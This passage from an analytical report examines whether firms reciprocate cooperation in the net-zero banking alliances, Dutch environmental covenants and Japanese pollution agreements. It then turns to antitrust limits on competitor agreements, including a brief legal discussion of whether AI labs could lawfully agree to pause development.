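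Suppose membership is worth 8 to each bank while everyone belongs, and 2 less each time the banks of one region leave. Staying also carries a legal and political risk, equivalent to a loss of 9 for a US bank, 7 for a Canadian bank, 5 for a Japanese bank and 1 for an EU bank. If exits did not affect the value of membership, only the US banks would leave. But their exit lowers the value to 6, so the Canadian banks leave, which lowers it to 4, so the Japanese banks leave too. The EU banks stay because membership is still worth 2 to them, which is more than their loss of 1.

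The banks in this example influence one another even though none of them wants to reciprocate. They leave in order of the pressure they face, but they would leave in the same order if they ignored one another and the risk rose steadily for all of them. The order of exits therefore cannot show how much of the collapse was contagion. The best evidence would be exits by firms whose own risk was low and had not changed, such as the insurers with little US business, but too few details are public to be sure why they left.

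Earlier departures may also have made leaving less embarrassing, since a bank that leaves after dozens of others attracts fewer headlines than the first to go. BNP Paribas, the EU's largest bank, was questioning the value of membership in June 2025 but did not want to attract headlines by leaving, according to another unnamed person cited in Insurance Journal.

The four Canadian banks that left on January 17 could not have been reacting to one another's announcements. They may have been reacting to the US exits or preparing for the inauguration. Royal Bank of Canada's chief executive had said ten days earlier that the alliance was in flux, and his bank left only after the other five. Sumitomo Mitsui cited "international trends", which could mean politics or other banks' exits (ESG Today, *Sumitomo Mitsui Becomes First Japanese Bank to Exit Net Zero Banking Alliance*).

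No published study appears to have estimated whether one member's exit made another's more likely. The closest study, by Hartanto and colleagues, examined the share prices of 102 listed banks between December 2024 and August 2025. The share prices of banks that left did not change significantly on average, but those of remaining members fell on several exit dates. The researchers conclude that investors thought staying became more costly as the alliance lost credibility. This fits the idea that exits made membership less valuable, but share prices reflect investors' expectations, not banks' reasons for leaving. News that prompted an exit, such as a new political threat, could also have lowered the remaining members' share prices directly.

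### What firms did after leaving

Most firms that left said they would keep their climate targets. SCOR, a French reinsurer, announced limits on insuring new gas fields the day it left the insurers' alliance. AXA published its first emissions targets for its insurance business about a month after leaving, shortly before the deadline it would have faced as a member. Both companies gave up their membership but still announced the kind of measures it called for. Firms would not do this if they were cutting back because others had.

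Wells Fargo was an exception. It dropped its 2050 target for financed emissions in March 2025, and a group of state attorneys general ended an investigation into the bank soon afterwards. Here too, relief from political pressure is a more obvious motive than reciprocity.

The remaining members weakened their joint commitments. In April 2025 the banks voted to aim to keep warming "well below" 2°C, while still striving for 1.5°C. According to the campaign group BankTrack in Leasing Life's *Net zero banks turn their back on crucial 1.5ºC climate target*, they also turned the target-setting rules into recommendations. Conditional cooperators might respond to exits this way. But the change may also have been an attempt to limit legal risk and keep members. Politicians had objected to the shared requirements, and the alliance had adjusted its rules before to keep large banks from leaving.

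Triodos, a Dutch bank, left on the day the alliance announced the new rules because it considered them too weak. It responded to other members' lower ambitions by leaving, whereas a conditional cooperator would have lowered its own.

Announced targets are poor evidence of actual lending, and no published study appears to have measured whether lending changed because banks left the alliances. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because oil prices also affect lending. The six largest Wall Street banks had just left when they provided 25% less financing for oil, gas and coal projects in the first seven months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024, but low oil prices had reduced the industry's spending.

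Research on banks that joined the alliances suggests that membership had little effect, so there was little for the collapse to reverse. Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, used European credit records and found that banks with net-zero commitments neither reduced lending to the sectors they had targeted nor increased lending to renewable energy projects. Their borrowers were no more likely than other borrowers to cut emissions. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even moderate effects.

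Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks’ Climate Commitments*, studied large loans that several banks make together. Banks on average shifted these loans away from high-emission industries, but banks that had signed climate commitments shifted no more than the others. Capera Romero and Artiga Gonzalez (2025), in *Cross-border Green Lending*, found that banks increased green lending across borders after joining the alliance, mostly in advanced economies. Both results on large loans may be right, because a bank can lend more to green projects without lending less to polluting ones.

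Investors at first expected the commitments to be costly. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem (2026), in *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, found that founding members' shares fell by about 2% when they joined, while later signings and exits had no significant effect. Founders may have intended to do more than later members, as in Climate Challenge, but the evidence on lending gives little sign that they did. If most banks had barely changed their lending, they had almost nothing to reverse when others left, so we cannot learn from the collapse whether banks stop cooperating when their rivals do.

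## Dutch environmental covenants

The requirements in Dutch environmental covenants were meant to be harder to avoid than those of the net-zero alliances. A bank that left the alliances no longer had to meet their requirements, but if a Dutch factory stayed out of its industry's covenant, the authority that issued its environmental permit could write similar requirements into the permit.

### From national targets to factory permits

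In the 1970s and 1980s the Dutch government passed environmental laws quickly and coordinated them poorly. Standards kept changing, companies dealt with several agencies that hardly communicated with each other, and officials struggled to keep up with permits and inspections. Under the National Environmental Policy Plan of 1989, the government would instead agree on targets with the industries that polluted most. In *De toekomst van Doelgroepenbeleid Milieu en Industrie (DMI)*, a report for the Dutch provinces, Van Swigchem, Singels and colleagues (2004) explain that companies wanted to know what the government would expect of them in the long run, and officials hoped that better relations would save them work.

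In the 1990s, the national government and the associations of provinces and municipalities signed covenants with 11 industries, including chemicals, metals, paper, dairy and printing, according to VROM's *Brief van de minister van Volkshuisvesting, Ruimtelijke Ordening en Milieubeheer* (2010), a letter to parliament from the environment minister. These industries caused 80–90% of industrial pollution. Trade associations negotiated for their members, and each industry accepted targets for 2000 and 2010 for the pollutants relevant to it. For example, the chemical industry had six targets for acidifying emissions and the paper industry had two.

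Individual companies then signed a declaration of intent, and every four years each wrote an environmental plan setting out what it would do towards its industry's targets. If the permitting authority approved the plan, the measures the company was certain to take became binding conditions of its permit. Companies reported their progress every year. The authority was supposed to use permits to force a comparable effort from companies that did not sign or that signed but did too little. Companies could therefore choose their methods and timing, but in principle all of them had to act.

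This procedure suited industries with a few large companies. Van Swigchem and colleagues list eight companies in oil and gas extraction but about 18,000 in the metal and electrical industry. Many small and medium-sized companies in that industry and in printing never used the plans and annual reports.

### Free riding on an industry's target

Meeting a joint target spares the whole industry from regulation, so firms are tempted to free ride. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, model an industry that must meet a joint target or face a tax on its emissions. Firms that join the agreement share the necessary cuts equally, and the others make none.

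Suppose ten identical firms must together cut 100 units of pollution, or the government will impose a rule that costs each of them 100. Cutting pollution gets harder as a firm does more of it, so the cost is half the square of the amount cut. If *k* firms join, then

*cost to each member = ½ × (100 ÷ k)² = 5,000 ÷ k²*

| Members | Cost to each member | Cost to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
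| 7 | 102 | 100, because the rule takes effect |
| 8 | 78 | 100, because the other seven give up |
| 9 | 62 | 0, because the other eight carry on |
| 10 | 50 | 0, because the other nine carry on |

Seven members would rather accept the rule than pay 102 each. With nine or ten members, any one of them can leave without the agreement collapsing. Only a group of eight is stable, because each member knows that the rule will follow if it leaves, so eight firms join and the other two free-ride.

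The industry still meets its target, but at a higher cost. Eight firms pay 625 in total, whereas all ten would have paid 500. The agreement may also never start, since a firm acting alone would have to spend 5,000. Dawson and Segerson still expect firms to form an agreement because all of them are better off with one. The model does not predict which firms will free ride, but Dawson and Segerson cite a European survey that found free riders were often small and medium-sized companies.

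A harsher threat can make free riding worse. If the threatened rule would cost each firm 150, six of the ten firms are willing to do all the work at 139 each, and the other four free ride. If the rule would cost each firm only 55, nine firms would refuse to pay 62 each, so the agreement needs all ten.

A self-interested firm in the original example joins if it expects exactly seven others to join, and stays out if it expects eight or nine. A conditional cooperator would be most willing to join when all nine others had. So if every firm joined an agreement that could succeed without all of them, that would be some evidence of reciprocity, provided that firms could have stayed out without consequence.

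Dutch permits were meant to prevent firms from avoiding cuts by refusing to sign a covenant. Suppose the authority makes every firm cut pollution by 10 units, whether or not it signs. A firm that signs chooses its own methods and pays 50, while a firm that refuses must use the methods in its permit and pays 60. Every firm then signs, whatever it expects its rivals to do. High participation in the Dutch covenants is therefore weak evidence of reciprocity.

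It is less certain that the permits worked as intended. Van Swigchem and colleagues could not tell how far companies' plans had led to revised permits or better enforcement. In 2007 companies also submitted only about 68% of the sections of their annual reports on time, according to an earlier letter to parliament, VROM's *Brief van de minister van Volkshuisvesting, Ruimtelijke Ordening en Milieubeheer* (2009).

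### What the industries achieved

Six industries, mostly those with fewer, larger companies, met nearly all their targets for 2000. The other five had no results yet. Van Swigchem and colleagues cautiously attribute much of this success to the covenants, because few other policies affected these emissions at the time. One exception was the international ban on chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer.

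The 2010 targets were more demanding, and companies were required only to try to meet them. By 2007 industry had cut sulfur dioxide by about 77% from its 1985 level and nitrogen oxides by 65%, against a target of 90% for both. It had met its targets for 18 of 31 other air pollutants and for almost all water pollutants. Total waste had fallen by only 8%. As with Canada's Responsible Care program, there is no comparison with companies that did not take part.

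A few companies accounted for much of the shortfall. The remaining sulfur dioxide problem came from a handful of sources in the metals industry. Industry met its carbon tetrachloride target from 2000 to 2005, but then missed it because of a single chemical company. The other companies did not obviously slacken in response, since industry still met its four other targets for ozone-damaging chemicals, but the international ban gave them little choice.

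### The official evaluation

In 2002 the environment ministry commissioned researchers at the University of Twente to evaluate the covenants. They examined 59 agreements on many environmental subjects, including three of the industry covenants. *Environmental negotiated agreements in the Netherlands* (2009), an article based on the evaluation, assesses the agreements positively overall, judging their success by effectiveness, efficiency and side effects such as learning and flexibility.

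Bressers, de Bruijn and colleagues (2011), in *Negotiation-based Policy Instruments and Performance*, examined why some agreements did better than others. They considered ambition and compliance as well as environmental results. A high rate of compliance may only reflect an easy target. An industry that promises a 50% cut and delivers 40% has missed its target, but it has cut eight times as much as one that promises 5% and delivers it.

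Much of the variation in ambition and results depended on the attitudes of company decision makers and on how much attention the parties paid to keeping costs down. An agreement's ambition may also have affected its results. The finding about attitudes is hard to interpret because the evaluation took place up to 13 years after the first agreements. Managers with favorable attitudes may have tried harder, or managers whose companies had met their targets cheaply may have come to like covenants.

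The evaluation, as summarized by van Swigchem and colleagues, also identified conditions that help a covenant succeed. It helps if the government has a credible alternative to impose should negotiations fail, and if the covenant's terms are specific enough to enforce. It also helps if the industry is fairly uniform and has a single body that can negotiate for it. Covenants worked better when nobody yet had a solution to the problem, because the parties could look for one together. But few covenants led to technological breakthroughs, and many depended on other policies for their effect.

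Managers' attitudes were important, but the threat of regulation may also have mattered. If almost every industry faced a similar threat, it could have pushed all of them to act without explaining why some did better than others. Bressers and colleagues also caution that some of the lessons may not apply in countries without the Netherlands' long tradition of consultation between government and industry.

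### The energy agreements of the 1990s

The government made long-term agreements on energy efficiency with individual industries. These ran from 1992 to 2000 and aimed to raise efficiency 20% above its 1989 level. Companies that took part received technical help, easier access to permits and protection from new energy rules. The government could exclude a company that made too little effort, and that company would then lose these benefits and fall under the ordinary rules.

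Gerrits and Oudshoff report in *Energy Efficiency through Long-Term Agreements* that about 1,250 companies and plants took part and that efficiency improved by 22.3%. Gerrits worked for the agency that supported the program and Oudshoff for the ministry responsible for it, but they also report that 13 of 24 industries missed their own targets. The program met its overall target mainly because the chemical industry, which used 35% of industrial energy, improved its efficiency by 25%.

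The agreements did not reduce industry's total carbon dioxide emissions, which were the same in 2000 as in 1990. The government had hoped for a 3% cut nationally, but companies would not accept a limit on their total emissions because it might have forced them to turn away business. A factory that uses 22.3% less energy per unit of output will use as much energy as before once its output grows by about 29%.

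Estimates of how much the agreements contributed to energy savings do not vary widely. *Do agreements enhance energy efficiency improvement* examines how the agreements changed companies' investment decisions and compares the reported savings with a model of what would have happened without them. Together, the two methods suggest that the agreements caused between a quarter and a half of the savings in manufacturing. Gerrits and Oudshoff cite two other studies that put the figure at a third to a half or more.

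If a quarter to a half of the 22.3% improvement was due to the agreements, they raised efficiency by roughly 6 to 11 percentage points over 11 years. This effect is larger than the one Morgenstern and colleagues thought likely for Climate Wise in the United States, though they measured energy spending over a shorter period. The Dutch agreements offered companies more help than Climate Wise did and were backed by ordinary regulation.

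The reported improvement is uncertain. Farla and Blok (2002), in *Industrial long-term agreements on energy efficiency in the Netherlands*, found that each industry measured progress in its own way and that the results were not objective or comparable. They recommended uniform rules and independent verification.

### Whether the targets asked for much

Critics of covenants argue that industries agree only to what they would have done anyway. Companies know more than officials about their own costs and investment plans, so they can present an easy target as a hard one. The estimates for the 1990s partly support this objection. Without the agreements, efficiency would have improved by about 11–17%, more than half of the 20% target.

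The objection is stronger for the Energy Efficiency Benchmarking Covenant, which the government signed with energy-intensive industry in 1999. Companies promised to be among the most efficient 10% in the world by 2012, and the government promised not to impose further national measures on their energy use or carbon dioxide emissions. The companies that joined used 94% of the energy in the eligible industries.

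CE Delft's *Dutch Energy Efficiency Benchmarking Covenant* reports that these companies were already 3.7% more efficient than the international benchmark on average when the covenant took effect. They improved by only about 0.5% a year between 1999 and 2007, while paying a reduced energy tax. In refining, metals and chemicals, CE Delft found smaller savings than it would have expected without the covenant. *Benchmarking the energy efficiency of Dutch industry* had already predicted that the covenant would save less energy than continuing the earlier agreements.

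Other industries signed a second round of long-term agreements, which ran from 2001. Members had to make every suitable efficiency investment that would pay for itself within five years. Companies outside the agreements already had to do the same by law, so members promised little extra on this point.

Supporters replied that results had been better than average. According to the text of the third agreement, published by RVO (2008), the Dutch enterprise agency, efficiency had improved by 2% a year over 15 years, well above the national rate. But industry may improve faster than households or offices for reasons unrelated to the agreements, so foreign companies in the same industries are a better comparison. Trinomics, a consultancy that helped evaluate the third agreement, reports savings of 2.1% a year from 2005 to 2011, hardly more than those of competitors elsewhere in Europe. Dutch industry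 representatives still credited the agreement with about half of the savings. The European comparison deserves more weight, though it may understate the effect if other countries had strong energy policies of their own.

The objection applies less well to the pollution covenants. An industry that aims to cut nitrogen oxides by 90% and manages 65% did not start with an easy target. It is still unclear, however, how much of the 65% cut was due to the covenant.

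### What replaced the covenants

The pollution covenants expired in 2010, and the government did not renew them. By then European Union rules covered most of the same subjects and left little for a national agreement to settle. VROM reported that the industries and authorities that had signed the covenants agreed with this decision. The minister credited the covenants with preparing companies for the European rules, and said the government would make further progress by gradually tightening regulations and permits. For greenhouse gases, the government relied mainly on the EU's emissions trading system, which requires large emitters to hold an allowance for every ton they release.

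The energy agreements lasted longer. The third ran until 2020, alongside a separate agreement for companies in the emissions trading system. In 2013, a national Energy Agreement made the separate agreement stricter. Officials began checking companies' progress and could withhold the benefits of membership from those that made too little, according to the IEA's *Long-Term Agreements (MEE) on Energy Efficiency*. The national agreement's plan to close coal-fired power plants conflicted with antitrust law.

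Permits, European rules and emissions trading remain the main controls on Dutch industrial pollution. The government has also begun to negotiate with the largest emitters one at a time, and in September 2025 it signed a non-binding letter of intent with the steelmaker Tata Steel. A company with its own target cannot leave the work to others in its industry. The same is true of factories that have made individual agreements with Japanese local governments since the 1960s.

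## Japanese pollution agreements and the Keidanren climate plan

Japanese cities began negotiating with individual factories because national law gave them almost no power over pollution. The model for these agreements was one that Yokohama reached in December 1964 with the owner of a planned power plant, according to the city's *Environmental Conservation Agreement* (2024).

### A coal plant in Yokohama

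Yokohama had reclaimed the site from the sea and sold it to Tokyo Electric, which planned to burn oil there. The national government then decided that the Electric Power Development Company should buy a third of the land and build a coal-fired plant. Residents were already protesting pollution from a nearby oil refinery, and they expected the city's Socialist mayor, Ichio Asukata, to clean up the air. A wind-tunnel experiment convinced the city that the coal plant would make the pollution significantly worse.

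Only the Ministry of International Trade and Industry could regulate a power plant's emissions. But Yokohama's contract with Tokyo Electric required the city's approval for any resale of the land, as Fujikura explains in the World Bank Institute's *Local Approaches to Environmental Compliance* (2005). The city needed the tax revenue, and the coal miners' union supported the mayor's party, so the city approved the sale in return for written promises rather than block the plant. The company agreed to burn low-sulfur Japanese coal, use the best available technology, generate less power when the air was especially bad and admit city inspectors. With the cleanest coal, the plant's flue gas would contain about 250 parts per million of sulfur oxides, while the national standard allowed 2,200.

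Yokohama made similar agreements as other companies built or expanded plants, and sulfur pollution in the city's air began to fall in 1966. By 1970 the large factories in one industrial area appear to have emitted about 60 tons of sulfur oxides a day, compared with the 300 tons forecast in 1966. The agreements were probably not the only cause, since the national government was also encouraging industry to use low-sulfur oil and passed a stricter air pollution law in 1968.

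The city could not get agreements for existing plants or from the many small and medium-sized firms. This suggests that its leverage mattered more than companies' goodwill, because companies that wanted to build needed much more from the city than those already operating.

Neighboring Kawasaki did better, signing pacts in 1970 with 39 factories that used 90% of the city's petroleum, according to the City of Kawasaki's *From Industrial Pollution to Urban Living Pollution*. But a change in national law that year confirmed that local governments could set stricter standards, and Kawasaki's new pollution ordinance took effect in 1972. The factories may have signed because they expected binding rules anyway.

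### What cities and companies exchanged

Ridgley (1996) reports in *Environmental Protection Agreements in Japan and the United States* that more than 40,000 companies had signed agreements with local governments by October 1992. Early agreements contained only general promises, but later ones could specify a plant's design, fuel, output and working hours. Emission limits could be 50% stricter than the law required. Some agreements also obliged the company to renegotiate as technology improved.

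Penalties varied widely. Some companies promised only to fix whatever had caused a violation. Others gave the city the right to shut the plant or cut off its water, or agreed to publish the details of their violations in a newspaper. It is unclear whether courts would enforce all these terms, because so many companies complied that few cases reached a judge.

Cities controlled land, zoning, water and sewerage, and could delay a permit if a company refused to cooperate. They could also offer public approval, which companies often named as their main reason for signing. An agrochemical manufacturer told Ridgley that the city dealt with residents' complaints on its behalf, and that without an agreement it would have struggled to persuade residents that changes to its plant were safe.

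Matsuno (2007), in *Pollution control agreements in Japan*, conducted two surveys and concluded that the agreements had largely brought traditional industrial pollution under control. He also found that companies had different incentives to sign than companies in voluntary agreements abroad. Schneider (2012), in *The Roles of Voluntariness and Coercion in Japanese Pollution Control Agreements*, goes further and calls the agreements informal regulation. He argues that companies faced an immediate threat from local officials, whereas many voluntary programs rely on the vague prospect of a future law.

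The government also helped companies buy pollution equipment, through tax breaks and cheap public loans. Elliott and Okubo ask whether the loans are the "forgotten hero" of Japan's environmental record. If companies used them to meet the terms of their agreements, it is hard to separate the effect of the loans from that of the agreements.

### Reciprocity between a city and a factory

Welch and Hibiki (2002), in *Japanese voluntary environmental agreements*, say that bargaining power and reciprocity help make the agreements effective. Since the parties are usually a city and a company, reciprocity would mean that the company makes more effort because the city has treated it fairly, and that the city is more accommodating in return. A company could keep its word to a cooperative mayor even while its competitors polluted freely, so evidence of reciprocity between a company and a city is not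 evidence of reciprocity among rivals.

Between a city and a company, too, reciprocity is hard to separate from bargaining power. Suppose a site near Tokyo is worth 100 a year more to a company than its next best site, and clean coal costs an extra 30 a year. Even a company that cares only about profit will promise to use clean coal to get the site. Once it owns the land, it could save 30 a year by switching back to dirty coal, whereas a reciprocating company would keep its promise.

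Companies kept their promises, but they had selfish reasons to do so. Fujikura writes that they complied because an agreement showed the city approved of their activities and ended residents' protests. A company that wanted to expand later would need the city's approval again. Ridgley writes that companies were reluctant to spoil their relationship with officials, which could reflect loyalty or fear of retaliation. To measure reciprocity, a researcher would need to find companies that kept their promises after the city had lost its power to reward or punish them.

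In a related study of the steelmaking city of Kitakyushu, Welch and Hibiki (2003) attribute the agreements' effectiveness to weak national and local statutes, pressure from residents, resources the city controlled and local regulatory power. These findings fit the bargaining explanation, and so does the city's history. Many residents worked for the polluters and at first did not complain. In the mid-1960s, women's groups began studying the pollution and made a film about it, although companies threatened to transfer their husbands. Pollution became the main issue in the 1971 election for mayor. The conservative incumbent won, but he had to promise stricter controls, and the city's pollution staff grew from eight people to 47. Local industry then gradually accepted that it had to cooperate.

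Factories in the city of Ube seem to have influenced one another more directly. In 1951 a city assembly committee resolved that every factory must install dust-catching equipment. Companies largely ignored the resolution, and someone destroyed monitoring equipment. Two years later, a vice president of the leading cement maker visited Europe and the United States and came home convinced that dust control was important. Local factories then began to act. However, cement makers found that recycling the dust they caught could make them more productive, so they may have been learning from a rival's success rather than reciprocating.

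Where the authorities limited an area's total pollution, each company's obligations also depended on those of the others. Ridgley notes that a business association or leading company sometimes negotiated who would make the cuts. Under a fixed limit, however, a factory that cuts less leaves more for its neighbors to cut. If the neighbors make up the difference, they are doing the opposite of conditional cooperators, who would also cut less.

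### Keidanren's climate plan

The Japan Business Federation, known as Keidanren, started its Voluntary Action Plan on the Environment in 1997. Industry associations chose their own targets, and Keidanren set an overall goal of keeping average carbon dioxide emissions from industry and energy producers between fiscal 2008 and 2012 at or below the 1990 level. Government committees reviewed the industries' progress, and from 2002 Keidanren also had its own evaluation committee. The plan covered 84% of energy-related emissions from industry and energy production, according to slides for an IEA workshop.

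Kiko Network complains in its *Fact sheet of the Keidanren Voluntary Action Plan* that Keidanren cited the plan when opposing stronger climate policies, and calls for comparing the plan with a carbon tax and emissions trading. This fits the preemption model, in which firms do just enough to prevent a law. Keidanren also kept the same overall goal from 1997 to 2012 (Kiko Network 2012). Japan eventually introduced a carbon tax, but it had no compulsory national emissions trading until 2026.

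Industries could set targets for total emissions, emissions per unit of output, energy use or energy efficiency. Kiko Network, an environmental group, argues that industries chose whichever measure made their target easiest to meet, and that those with efficiency targets made arbitrary assumptions about future production. As with the Dutch energy agreements, an industry could meet an efficiency target while its total emissions rose.

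The participants nevertheless stayed well below their overall limit. In fiscal 2008, emissions from the 34 industries under the limit were 10.5% below the 1990 level, according to Keidanren's *2009 年度 環境自主行動計画第三者評価委員会 評価報告書* (2010), the evaluation committee's report. They were 12.3% below in fiscal 2010, according to Japan for Sustainability, and 10.1% below in fiscal 2011. In 2010, 24 of the 34 industries emitted less than in 1990, so the other ten could emit as much as in 1990 or more without endangering the joint target. This left room for free riding, though some of those ten may have grown faster.

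The recession makes the results look better. Emissions rose by 5.3% between fiscal 2009 and 2010, so they must have been about 17% below the 1990 level in 2009. They rose again in 2011, when utilities burned more fossil fuel after the Fukushima accident. These swings suggest that the economy and the supply of nuclear power affected yearly emissions more than companies' efforts did.

### Credits and the choice of accounts

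Participants could also buy credits for emission cuts made abroad under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The electric utilities used about 64 million tons of credits in their fiscal 2008 results, which lowered their reported emissions per unit of electricity. This also lowered the reported emissions of the factories that bought the electricity.

Suppose a utility emits 400,000 tons and uses credits for 64,000 of them, so its reported emissions fall by 16%. A factory that buys a quarter of the utility's electricity can then report 84,000 tons instead of 100,000, even if it uses as much electricity as before and the power plants burn as much coal.

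Buying credits still shows some commitment, because credits cost money. Utilities and steelmakers became major buyers because their industries had pledged targets for 2008–12, according to Eco-Business' *Japan government bought no UN carbon credits in 2011/12*. A steel federation official quoted in International Business Times' *Japan steelmakers see CO2 credit yield drop by 3 million tonnes* had not heard of any steelmaker selling its credits for a profit. Companies that had joined only for show could have missed their targets and saved the money. But companies may have bought credits to avoid stricter laws, and there is no sign that one industry bought them because another had.

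The results also depend on who counts as responsible for emissions from power plants. Keidanren attributed them to the users of the electricity, so its members' total excluded emissions from powering homes. On this basis, Kiko Network estimated that the participating industries' emissions fell from 560 million tons in 1990 to 460 million in 2010. When it attributed the power plant emissions to the electricity producers instead, the total rose from 690 million to 740 million tons over the same period.

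Attributing emissions to users makes sense for judging a factory's electricity use, which the factory can reduce. It is less suitable for judging the whole plan, because the utilities belonged to it and chose which fuels to burn.

Akimoto, Tokushige and colleagues (2015), researchers at a Japanese technology institute, write in *Overview of the Voluntary Action Plan in Japan and Quantitative Analyses* that the plan made an important contribution to Japan's Kyoto result, a cut of 8.4% against a target of 6%. But Tokushige, Akimoto and colleagues (2015) found in *Analysis on Emission Reduction Efforts of GHG Emissions in Japan* that energy intensity, the energy used per unit of output, often improves when the economy grows faster. A factory running at full capacity usually needs less energy per ton of product, so such an improvement doesn't prove that companies tried harder.

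Comparing participants with Japanese industry as a whole is also little help in estimating the plan's effect, because the participants produced most of the industrial sector's emissions. Between 1990 and 2010, the sector's emissions fell by 12.5% and the participants' by 12.3%. The plan may well have encouraged some savings, but these figures don't measure them.

### From the GX League to compulsory trading

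In 2023 the government launched emissions trading through the GX ("green transformation") League, a voluntary group of companies. Members set their own targets for fiscal 2025 and 2030. A company that missed its target could buy credits or explain why, according to S&P Global's *Japan set to launch emissions trading system in April* (2023). Compulsory trading replaced this arrangement in April 2026.

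| | Voluntary stage, 2023–26 | Compulsory stage, from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | More than 700 | 300–400, each emitting at least 100,000 tons a year |
| Share of Japan's emissions | 50–60% | About 60% |
| Who sets the requirement | Each company | Government, mostly through efficiency benchmarks |
| If a company emits too much | Buys credits or explains | Buys allowances or credits, or pays a penalty |

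Companies now receive free allowances and must hold enough to match their verified emissions. For fiscal 2026 the government set a price floor of ¥1,700 a ton and a ceiling of ¥4,300, about $27. The penalty is 1.1 times the ceiling price for each ton a company fails to cover, according to Climate Integrate (2026), a Japanese think tank. A company that emits 1 million tons and receives allowances for 950,000 would pay at most ¥215 million for the allowances it lacks, or about ¥237 million in penalties if it bought none.

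The scheme is stricter than the GX League but does not cap total emissions. Hirata (2026), who directs Climate Integrate, suggests that free allowances, adjustments for particular industries and a low price may give companies little incentive to cut emissions. Free allowances need not weaken the incentive, because a company that is short of allowances still saves the price of one for every ton it avoids emitting. The low price is a more serious problem, since a company will not make a cut that costs ¥10,000 a ton to avoid paying ¥4,300.

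A week into the compulsory stage, S&P Global (2026) expected demand for carbon credits to remain weak through fiscal 2026, partly because companies would not learn their final allocations until later. The market for allowances is due to open in 2027, according to Eco-Business' *Japan sets 2026 price band for carbon market*. It is therefore too early to know whether compulsory trading will cut emissions more than the voluntary stage did.

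Companies that joined the voluntary stage produced nearly as large a share of national emissions as the compulsory scheme covers, so recruiting them was probably not the main problem. The larger change is that companies can no longer choose their own targets or excuse a missed target by explaining it. METI, the economy ministry, says the new measures should improve fairness and effectiveness, which suggests it did not expect companies to hold one another to their promises.

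METI had planned the voluntary stage as a trial, so its replacement does not prove that it failed. Companies that joined in 2023 could use the trial to prepare for compulsory trading or influence its rules. The large membership is therefore weak evidence that companies joined because their rivals had.

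## Antitrust law and agreements to hold back

A company that decides on its own to delay a product or spend more on safety rarely breaks antitrust law. If it agrees with its rivals to do the same thing, the agreement may be illegal even if the public would benefit. This is a problem for firms that will cooperate only if their rivals do, because they want to agree on what each will do and how the others can check. Antitrust law limited how the US chemical association could punish its members, and fear of antitrust suits helped break up the insurers' climate alliance.

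### Two ways to judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade to some extent, so US courts ban only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, studying the market and weighing the agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without considering the reasons for them. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output.

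Suppose three bakers agree to share a delivery van, and three others agree to bake no more than 500 loaves a day each. A court would judge the first agreement by the rule of reason and might well approve it, because the van lowers the bakers' costs. It would probably condemn the second without considering the bakers' reasons, even if they wanted to reduce the smoke from their ovens.

An agreement between AI developers to pause work on new models looks much like the second case. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat it as a limit on output and therefore as illegal per se. But Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that courts may instead apply the rule of reason when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, or when a product could not exist without some agreement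 between competitors. In 1984 the Supreme Court used the rule of reason to judge limits on televised college football, because teams must agree on rules to play at all, but it still found the limits illegal.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust cases. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

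### Safety as a defense

The Supreme Court considered a safety defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics banned competitive bidding, so engineers could not discuss fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that engineers competing on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

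The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Even under the rule of reason, judges may therefore ask only how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is too dangerous in a particular industry. Safety can still count indirectly. For instance, if developers agreed on a common safety test, customers could compare their models more easily, which might increase competition. An agreement to delay dangerous models is harder to defend, since its benefit comes from the developers competing less.

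Judges also have reason to be suspicious, because companies have used safety as a pretext. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of a model code that many governments adopted. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give the steel companies immunity from antitrust liability.

Felstead suggests that courts might treat AI more leniently than engineering, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had not bought anything from the developers. But this is only a difference of degree, since a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer.

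### Carmakers and cleaner exhaust

Some agreements that companies presented as cooperation on pollution have kept them from reducing it. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest US carmakers and their trade association under Section 1. The carmakers had agreed in 1955 to share their patents on pollution controls royalty-free, and they described their joint program as a way to solve the problem faster. The government alleged that they had really agreed not to compete in developing the controls and to install them only on dates they had set together.

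Sharing patents may spread a good device quickly, but it gives a company less reason to invent one, because its rivals will get it free. The carmakers settled later that year without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement, a court order known as a consent decree, prohibited them from agreeing to hold back pollution controls and restricted their exchange of confidential technical information. No court ruled on whether the agreement was illegal per se, so the case shows that the government was willing to challenge it, but not how a judge would have applied the law.

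In a similar case, the European Commission formally found in July 2021 that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded between 2009 and 2014 over systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. The companies had agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and had assured one another that none would clean exhaust much better than the law required. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen about €875 million in total. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel.

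The Commission treated the agreement as a restriction "by object", a category for agreements so likely to harm competition that the Commission need not prove their effects. This resembles the American per se rule, except that companies in Europe may still try to show that an agreement's benefits justify it. The Commission had no concerns about some of the carmakers' cooperation, such as their agreement on a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank, which did not stop any of them from building a cleaner car.

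### Washing machines and coal plants

It is harder to judge agreements that require companies to do more for the environment than they otherwise would. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission approved an agreement among manufacturers that sold nearly all the washing machines in Europe. They had promised to stop making or importing the least energy-efficient models. The agreement restricted competition, since customers could no longer buy these models, some of which were cheap.

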